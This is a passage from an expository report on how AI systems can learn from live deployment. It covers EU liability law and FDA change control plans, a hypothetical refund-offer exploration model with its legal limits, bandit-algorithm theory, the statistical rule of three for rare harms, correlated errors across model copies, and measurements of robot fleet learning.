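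The Directive also depends on national laws, which the member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. An individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person has to rely on the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The European Commission has dropped its proposal for a separate law on AI liability, so the rules for claims based on carelessness still differ from country to country.

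In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the company was liable.

### Planned changes to medical software

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a practical way to approve software that will change. In 2022, Congress authorized the agency to accept a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application. The manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

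In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommended three parts for such a plan:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they may affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining every three months on scans from new hospitals. The protocol might require each new version to detect at least 90 percent of the strokes in a test set never used for training before it can go to hospitals. If a new version detects only 88 percent, hospitals keep the old one. If the company also wants the software to look for tumours, it must submit a new application, because the plan covers only the original purpose.

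This resembles the tests that Cursor runs before releasing a checkpoint, except that a regulator has reviewed the procedure in advance. The software can improve for years using scans that doctors would have taken anyway. The plan doesn't allow the company to show doctors doubtful readings to find out what happens. That would normally be a clinical investigation, with its own rules on consent and ethical review. Change control plans therefore make it easier to release what a model has learned, but not to run risky trials from which it might learn something new.

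### A model that tries new refund offers

Suppose an online shop in the EU uses a model to answer complaints. When an order arrives a day late and the customer has no right to compensation, the model normally offers €10 as goodwill. To find better offers, the shop has the model try something else in 5 percent of these conversations. The model's reward is the customer's spending over the next six months, minus the cost of the offer.

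| What the model tries | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a refund that is due | Prohibited | Customers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, and they have further rights if goods are faulty |
| Saying falsely that an offer ends today | Prohibited | EU consumer law bans misleading commercial practices |
| Offering €5, €10 or €20 at random | Generally allowed | The shop owes nothing, and chance alone determines the amount |
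| Offering less to people who rarely complain | Uncertain | It depends on the data the model uses, what the shop discloses and whether the practice is unfair |
| Wording replies so that anxious customers give up | Uncertain, and prohibited in serious cases | Consumer law protects vulnerable customers, and Article 5 of the AI Act applies if the harm is significant |

The shop should remove the prohibited actions from the model's options before the model starts. The shop also has to watch for indirect discrimination, because a model without data on customers' ethnic origin might still learn to make lower offers in certain postcodes.

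Customer service of this kind is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the shop doesn't need the written consent that Article 61 requires. It does have to make clear that customers are talking to an AI system. A disappointing offer causes no injury or damage to property, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't apply either. The shop still needs a legal ground for training on the conversations, even if the offers are lawful.

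An exploratory offer can also bind the company that makes it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The decision doesn't bind European courts, but a shop would be unwise to assume that it could withdraw a €500 promise because the model had made it as an experiment.

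The shop can limit this risk by capping its offers. Out of 100,000 such complaints a year, the model explores in 5,000. If no offer exceeds €20, exploration costs at most €10 more than usual each time, or €50,000 a year. The shop could also reverse most of the harm to customers by later paying the difference to everyone who received less than €10, though few trials on live systems are this easy to correct.

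A clear legal prohibition rules out an action and leaves the model free to try others. When the law is uncertain, a careful company may also rule out trials that a court would have allowed, and it can't learn which ones those are by collecting more customer data. It needs a court ruling or guidance from a regulator, which may take years and may come only after a less careful company has tried the same thing.

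## Whether very large deployment makes up for caution in each interaction

A model that serves a billion people may not need to take much risk with any one of them if it learns a little from every conversation. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, make the optimistic case that "the broader the deployment, the richer the signal for continued improvement". RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* similarly argues that driverless cars would cover more miles and learn faster if more people used them.

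In the method of Dong and colleagues, a model plays a game, writes down general lessons from the records, and then trains to act the same way without the lessons as it does with them. The improved model then repeats the cycle. In one game, the model had to cross a 3-by-3 frozen lake with two holes in the ice, without being told the rules. A small model reached the goal on 7.3 percent of the maps at first, and 31.1 percent after training on lessons from its own games.

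The experiment shows that a model can learn from experience without anyone scoring its actions. But it doesn't test the claim about breadth, because the number of users never varied and falling through the ice in the game harmed nobody. More records alone may not help much. In a second game, a box-pushing puzzle, training on the raw records raised the success rate only from 7.5 to 7.8 percent, while training on lessons drawn from them raised it to 21.4 percent.

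How far scale can make up for caution depends on what the caution forbids.

### A limit on average loss

Scale helps most when the rule only requires average performance to stay above a minimum, as in a conservative bandit. The extra loss from this rule grows at most logarithmically with the number of interactions, so the average extra loss per interaction shrinks. In the earlier simulation, the theoretical limit on this loss was about 5,400 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.54 per round. Even if that limit were three times as high over a billion rounds, it would be only 0.000016 per round.

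Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot every week, and the company sets aside 1 percent of them, or 12 million, for tests. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a 1 percent relative change in a 5 percent rate takes about 3 million people in each version, so the company can run about two tests a week, or 100 a year. If one idea in ten brings a real gain of 1 percent and the tests detect 80 percent of these, the company finds about eight, which together raise the rate from 5 to about 5.4 percent. A company with 12 million weekly users, testing on the same share of them, would need nearly a year to finish one test.

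Large services have an even clearer advantage with rare problems. Suppose one user in a million runs into a particular software fault each week, and twenty tries are enough to evaluate a new fix. The large service gets 1,200 cases a week. If it tries the fix on 1 percent of them, or 12 cases, it finishes the evaluation in under two weeks. The smaller company gets only 12 cases a week, so at the same rate it needs more than three years, by which time the software will probably have changed.

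### Learning from many users at once

The conservative bandit algorithm receives the result of each choice before it makes the next. A chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users has to answer thousands of people before it receives the result of the first conversation. The company can instead learn in batches, keeping the model's behaviour unchanged while it collects results and then updating the model.

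Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that a learner needs surprisingly few batches. Their algorithm tries all the remaining actions equally often within a batch, then drops the ones that look clearly worse. Everyone in the last batch gets the action with the best average so far. With K actions, T users and M batches, the worst-case regret is at most

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

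multiplied by some logarithmic factors. For a billion users, the part that depends on T falls quickly as the number of batches grows:

| Number of batches | Regret grows as | Value for a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 139,000 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 63,000 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 44,000 |
| An update after every user | T^(1/2) | 32,000 |

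With three batches, the first covers about 139,000 users, the second runs until about 52 million users have been covered in total, and the third covers everyone else. Many people in the second batch still get an inferior action, but by then the remaining actions are nearly as good as the best one. Gao and colleagues also proved that a learner can't do much better by choosing each batch's size as it goes.

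A learner needs more batches to do as well as possible when some actions are clearly worse than others. For that case, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a regret bound that contains the factor T^(1/B), where T is the number of users and B is the number of batches. For a billion users, this factor is 63 with five batches and 2.7 with 21. Once the number of batches is proportional to the logarithm of T, more frequent updates reduce the regret by at most a constant factor.

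These results require a fixed list of actions whose average rewards don't change. Each user's result must also be independent of the others, and the results of one batch must arrive before the next begins. If the company needs a month to find out whether a repair harmed a customer's payments, five batches take five months however many customers it has. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance. A company that needs that guarantee would have to confine the early batches to a small share of its traffic.

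Exploring in parallel is harder when a trial takes several steps. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents that each had to choose one of ten paths and found out its reward only at the end. Optimistic agents with the same data calculated the same upper limits, so they all took the path with the highest limit and learned nearly the same thing. It took 100,000 of them to match the average regret of 100 agents that each started from a different random guess about the rewards.

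Random guesses can also hinder exploration if an agent changes them too often. In another simulation, agents started in the middle of a chain of 100 points with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other. Agents that made a new guess at every step kept turning round, so they almost never reached either end, and adding more agents did not help. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy solve this by giving each agent a random seed that it keeps throughout the task. About half the agents then go left and half go right, and they keep going until one reaches an end and the others learn which end has the reward.

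*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a well-coordinated group of agents can gain. With N agents, the bound on each agent's regret falls in proportion to 1/√N. Going from a million agents to 100 million therefore cuts the bound for each agent to a tenth, but makes the bound on their total regret ten times as large. The proof assumes identical agents that share their data and pursue the same goal in copies of one environment, so it doesn't cover customers with different software and aims.

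### A ban on an action

If a company forbids an action altogether, even a billion users provide no direct evidence about it. When the forbidden action is the better one, the total loss grows with the number of interactions, whereas the loss from a floor is spread more thinly across them. In the example at the start, an assistant that never tried the better fix lost 200 repairs over a thousand bugs. Over a billion bugs, it would lose 200 million.

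The assistant might still infer something about the forbidden fix from the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when a learner that never explores will succeed in the long run, given what it already knows about how the rewards are related. Roughly, the results of an inferior action must be enough to reveal that it is inferior. Suppose the assistant knows that one of two fixes works 90 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, but not which is which. If it keeps using the worse one, it will see a 40 percent success rate and switch. In the original example, the usual fix's 70 percent success rate gives no information about the new one, so the assistant never has a reason to switch.

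A company can also allow every action on its list but forbid deliberate experiments, so that each user always gets what currently looks best for them. This kind of ban leaves more room for learning because users differ. If one fix looks best for a customer with old software and another for a customer with new software, the assistant collects evidence about both without giving anyone an answer it expects to be worse.

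In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) proved that a learner can do well without deliberately exploring. Their learner describes each user by a list of numbers, estimates a list of weights for each of two actions, and always picks the action with the higher predicted reward. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

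The main condition is what they call covariate diversity. For every possible list of weights u, the matrix

E[XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least some fixed number λ₀ above zero. Here E is an average over users, and the 1{...} term counts only users for whom Xᵀu is zero or more. In plain words, however wrong the learner's current estimates are, each action must still look best to a varied group of users. If no list X is longer than x_max, the learner picks each action with a probability of at least λ₀/x_max².

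For example, suppose ten independent yes-or-no facts describe each user, each answer is equally common, and the learner codes them as +1 and −1. Then λ₀ is 1/2 and x_max² is 10, so each action goes to at least one user in 20 on average. The proof also assumes that users are drawn independently from an unchanging population and that rewards depend on X linearly or through a simple curve. Without enough diversity, or with more than two actions, the learner may still succeed, but it may also settle permanently on an inferior policy.

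Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts without exploration and begins to explore only when a statistical test on the incoming data indicates that the greedy method is failing. They also cite a comparison on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy learner outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Deliberate exploration is therefore often unnecessary for choosing among familiar actions.

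The condition is less helpful for discovering something new. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) points out that it implies each action is best for a constant fraction of users. It therefore excludes a new repair that is better for everybody, which is the discovery a company would most like to make. Raghavan and colleagues reached a similar result under a different condition, in which small random variations in the descriptions of users and actions supply the diversity. That condition doesn't help discover a repair that nobody has put on the list, because there is no description of it to vary.

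### Rare harm and the rule of three

Some restrictions exist because an action might occasionally cause a disaster. Evidence about such a small risk accumulates slowly, even when the deployment is large and nothing goes wrong.

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of N harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that N clean trials can't exclude at 95 percent confidence, which is approximately

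p = 3/N.

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as three in a billion after a billion harmless conversations. At that rate, the next billion conversations would cause three disasters on average. A larger service can establish a lower rate per conversation, but it also has more conversations in which a disaster could happen.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least this safe. The website Driverless Future gives a figure of 291 million miles, based on fatal crashes instead of deaths. Counting crashes fits the assumption of independence better, because deaths in the same crash are not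 independent.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. A million cars would take 11 hours, but if their software were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, about 30 people would be expected to die in that time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release, because fleets of the size then in use would need tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

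Measuring an improvement takes even longer than ruling out a bad result. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that driverless cars would need to drive 5 billion miles to show that they cause 20 percent fewer deaths. It criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes to count.

Engineers normally know more about a car than its mileage. A researcher who worked on a later version of the calculation argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, that confidence in a car after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose a car either has no fatal flaw or has one that causes a fatal crash every 100 million miles on average. If engineers initially put the probability of a flaw at 10 percent, 100 million miles without a fatal crash reduce it to about 4 percent. If they start at 50 percent,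 the same miles reduce it to about 27 percent.

The count also applies only to the system that produced it. Cursor releases a new checkpoint several times a day, so a long clean record comes mostly from earlier versions. Some of that evidence carries over if the new version behaves similarly, but the rule of three doesn't measure how much.

### Dividing the risk among more people

A company can keep each user's risk small by spreading experimental answers across more people. Suppose a test requires 3 million experimental answers, each with a one in a million chance of seriously harming someone. If 3,000 people receive a thousand answers each, each person's risk is about one in a thousand. If 3 million people receive one each, it is one in a million. The expected number of cases of serious harm is three either way, because it equals the number of answers multiplied by the risk of each.

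Spreading the trials across many people can reduce total harm if the damage builds up when one person goes through repeated trials. For example, someone might recover easily from one piece of bad advice but not from a hundred. The company can also stop early if it notices the first injury, although a pattern may be harder to see among 3 million people in different places.

The benefits of the trials grow with the number of users. Three million trials do the same harm whether the resulting improvement reaches 10 million people or a billion. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and a larger service has more future users to benefit. But a larger service can also look for smaller gains. Detecting a change of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent takes a hundred times as many people, about 300 million in each version. At the same risk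 per answer, the expected number of injuries in the experimental group rises from three to 300.

### The same mistake in every copy

The rule of three and the usual sample sizes depend on independent trials, and copies of one model are not independent the way different people are. If a thousand shops each hire their own engineer, and each engineer has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a new payment system, about ten shops will have trouble. If all thousand use the same model instead, and the model has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding the system, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that no shop has trouble and a 1 percent chance that every shop does.

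Correlation also reduces what a company learns from a large number of conversations. If the errors in any two of N conversations have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent conversations. With a million conversations and a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to about 100. Testing the same model on more of the same requests would hardly improve the estimate. The company would need different kinds of requests, or several models with different weaknesses.

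One advantage of identical copies is that a correction can reach all of them at once. But the company first has to notice the error, and an error that every copy makes can look like normal behaviour.

Differences between users cause another problem, because data from one group can make results worse for another. Raghavan and colleagues proved this with an example based on driving directions. Suppose most drivers can use only the north bridge, while a minority can use either the north or the south bridge. The majority's trips give a precise estimate of the north bridge's travel time. An optimistic algorithm will then tend to send the minority over the south bridge, because its travel time is less certain and might be shorter. If the south bridge is slower, the extra exploration makes the minority's trips longer.

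In one version of an example from Raghavan and colleagues, the minority's regret grows with the square root of the number of users when the algorithm serves everyone, but stays below a constant when it serves the minority alone. In a slightly different version, the minority does much better with the majority's data. They proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the minority's results with and without that data. The harm to the minority nearly disappears if the learner is greedy and the data are diverse enough, but a company may not know whether its data are diverse enough.

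Experience may not transfer between models either. Dong and colleagues trained their small model on lessons that a larger model had drawn from the larger model's games. The small model's success rate on the frozen lake reached 22.7 percent, compared with 31.1 percent when it trained on lessons from games it had played itself. Some of the larger model's strategies may have been too difficult for the small one.

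Many business customers also don't allow a provider to train on their data, and competing providers rarely share failed experiments. If five companies each run the same risky trial because none publishes the result, the expected harm is five times that of one shared trial. A billion users divided among five companies therefore provide less knowledge than a billion users of one system, and may bear more risk.

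### How measured gains grow with deployment

Recent measurements come mainly from robots. *SOP* (2026) compared one, two and four robots that practised for up to 180 minutes. The final success rate rose from 80.5 percent with one robot to 92.5 percent with four, and learning sped up roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The larger group also collected more data, so part of the improvement may come from additional practice.

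*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measured how much practice robots needed to reach the same success rate at picking up a bowl and putting it down:

| Robots | Attempts per robot | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 147 | 588 |
| 8 | 64 | 512 |

Eight robots needed about 25 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for two robots. Their combined number of attempts was only 21 percent lower, so the larger group mainly saved time. A single robot needed the fewest attempts in total, about as many as each robot in the group of four. It always saw the same background, while the groups had to learn to ignore differences between their workplaces.

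*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports the largest experiment, with fleets of up to 96 robots. Larger fleets generally improved more, but they also had more data. A robot or its software developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time because the other robots kept working. However, people have more attempts to label and more scenes to reset as the fleet grows.

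Wang and colleagues call this process a data flywheel, in which deployment keeps supplying experience that improves the robots. The measurements support this for fleets of up to 96 robots practising known tasks. A chatbot with 1.2 billion users has more than ten million times as many users as the largest fleet had robots, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to that scale.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how language models' gains grow with the number of live users. Asghari and colleagues measured how gains grow with the amount of feedback, but the feedback came from a simulated rater. Cursor and Meta reported improvements from real use without comparing larger and smaller groups of users, so outsiders can't tell how much a tenfold increase in users would have added.
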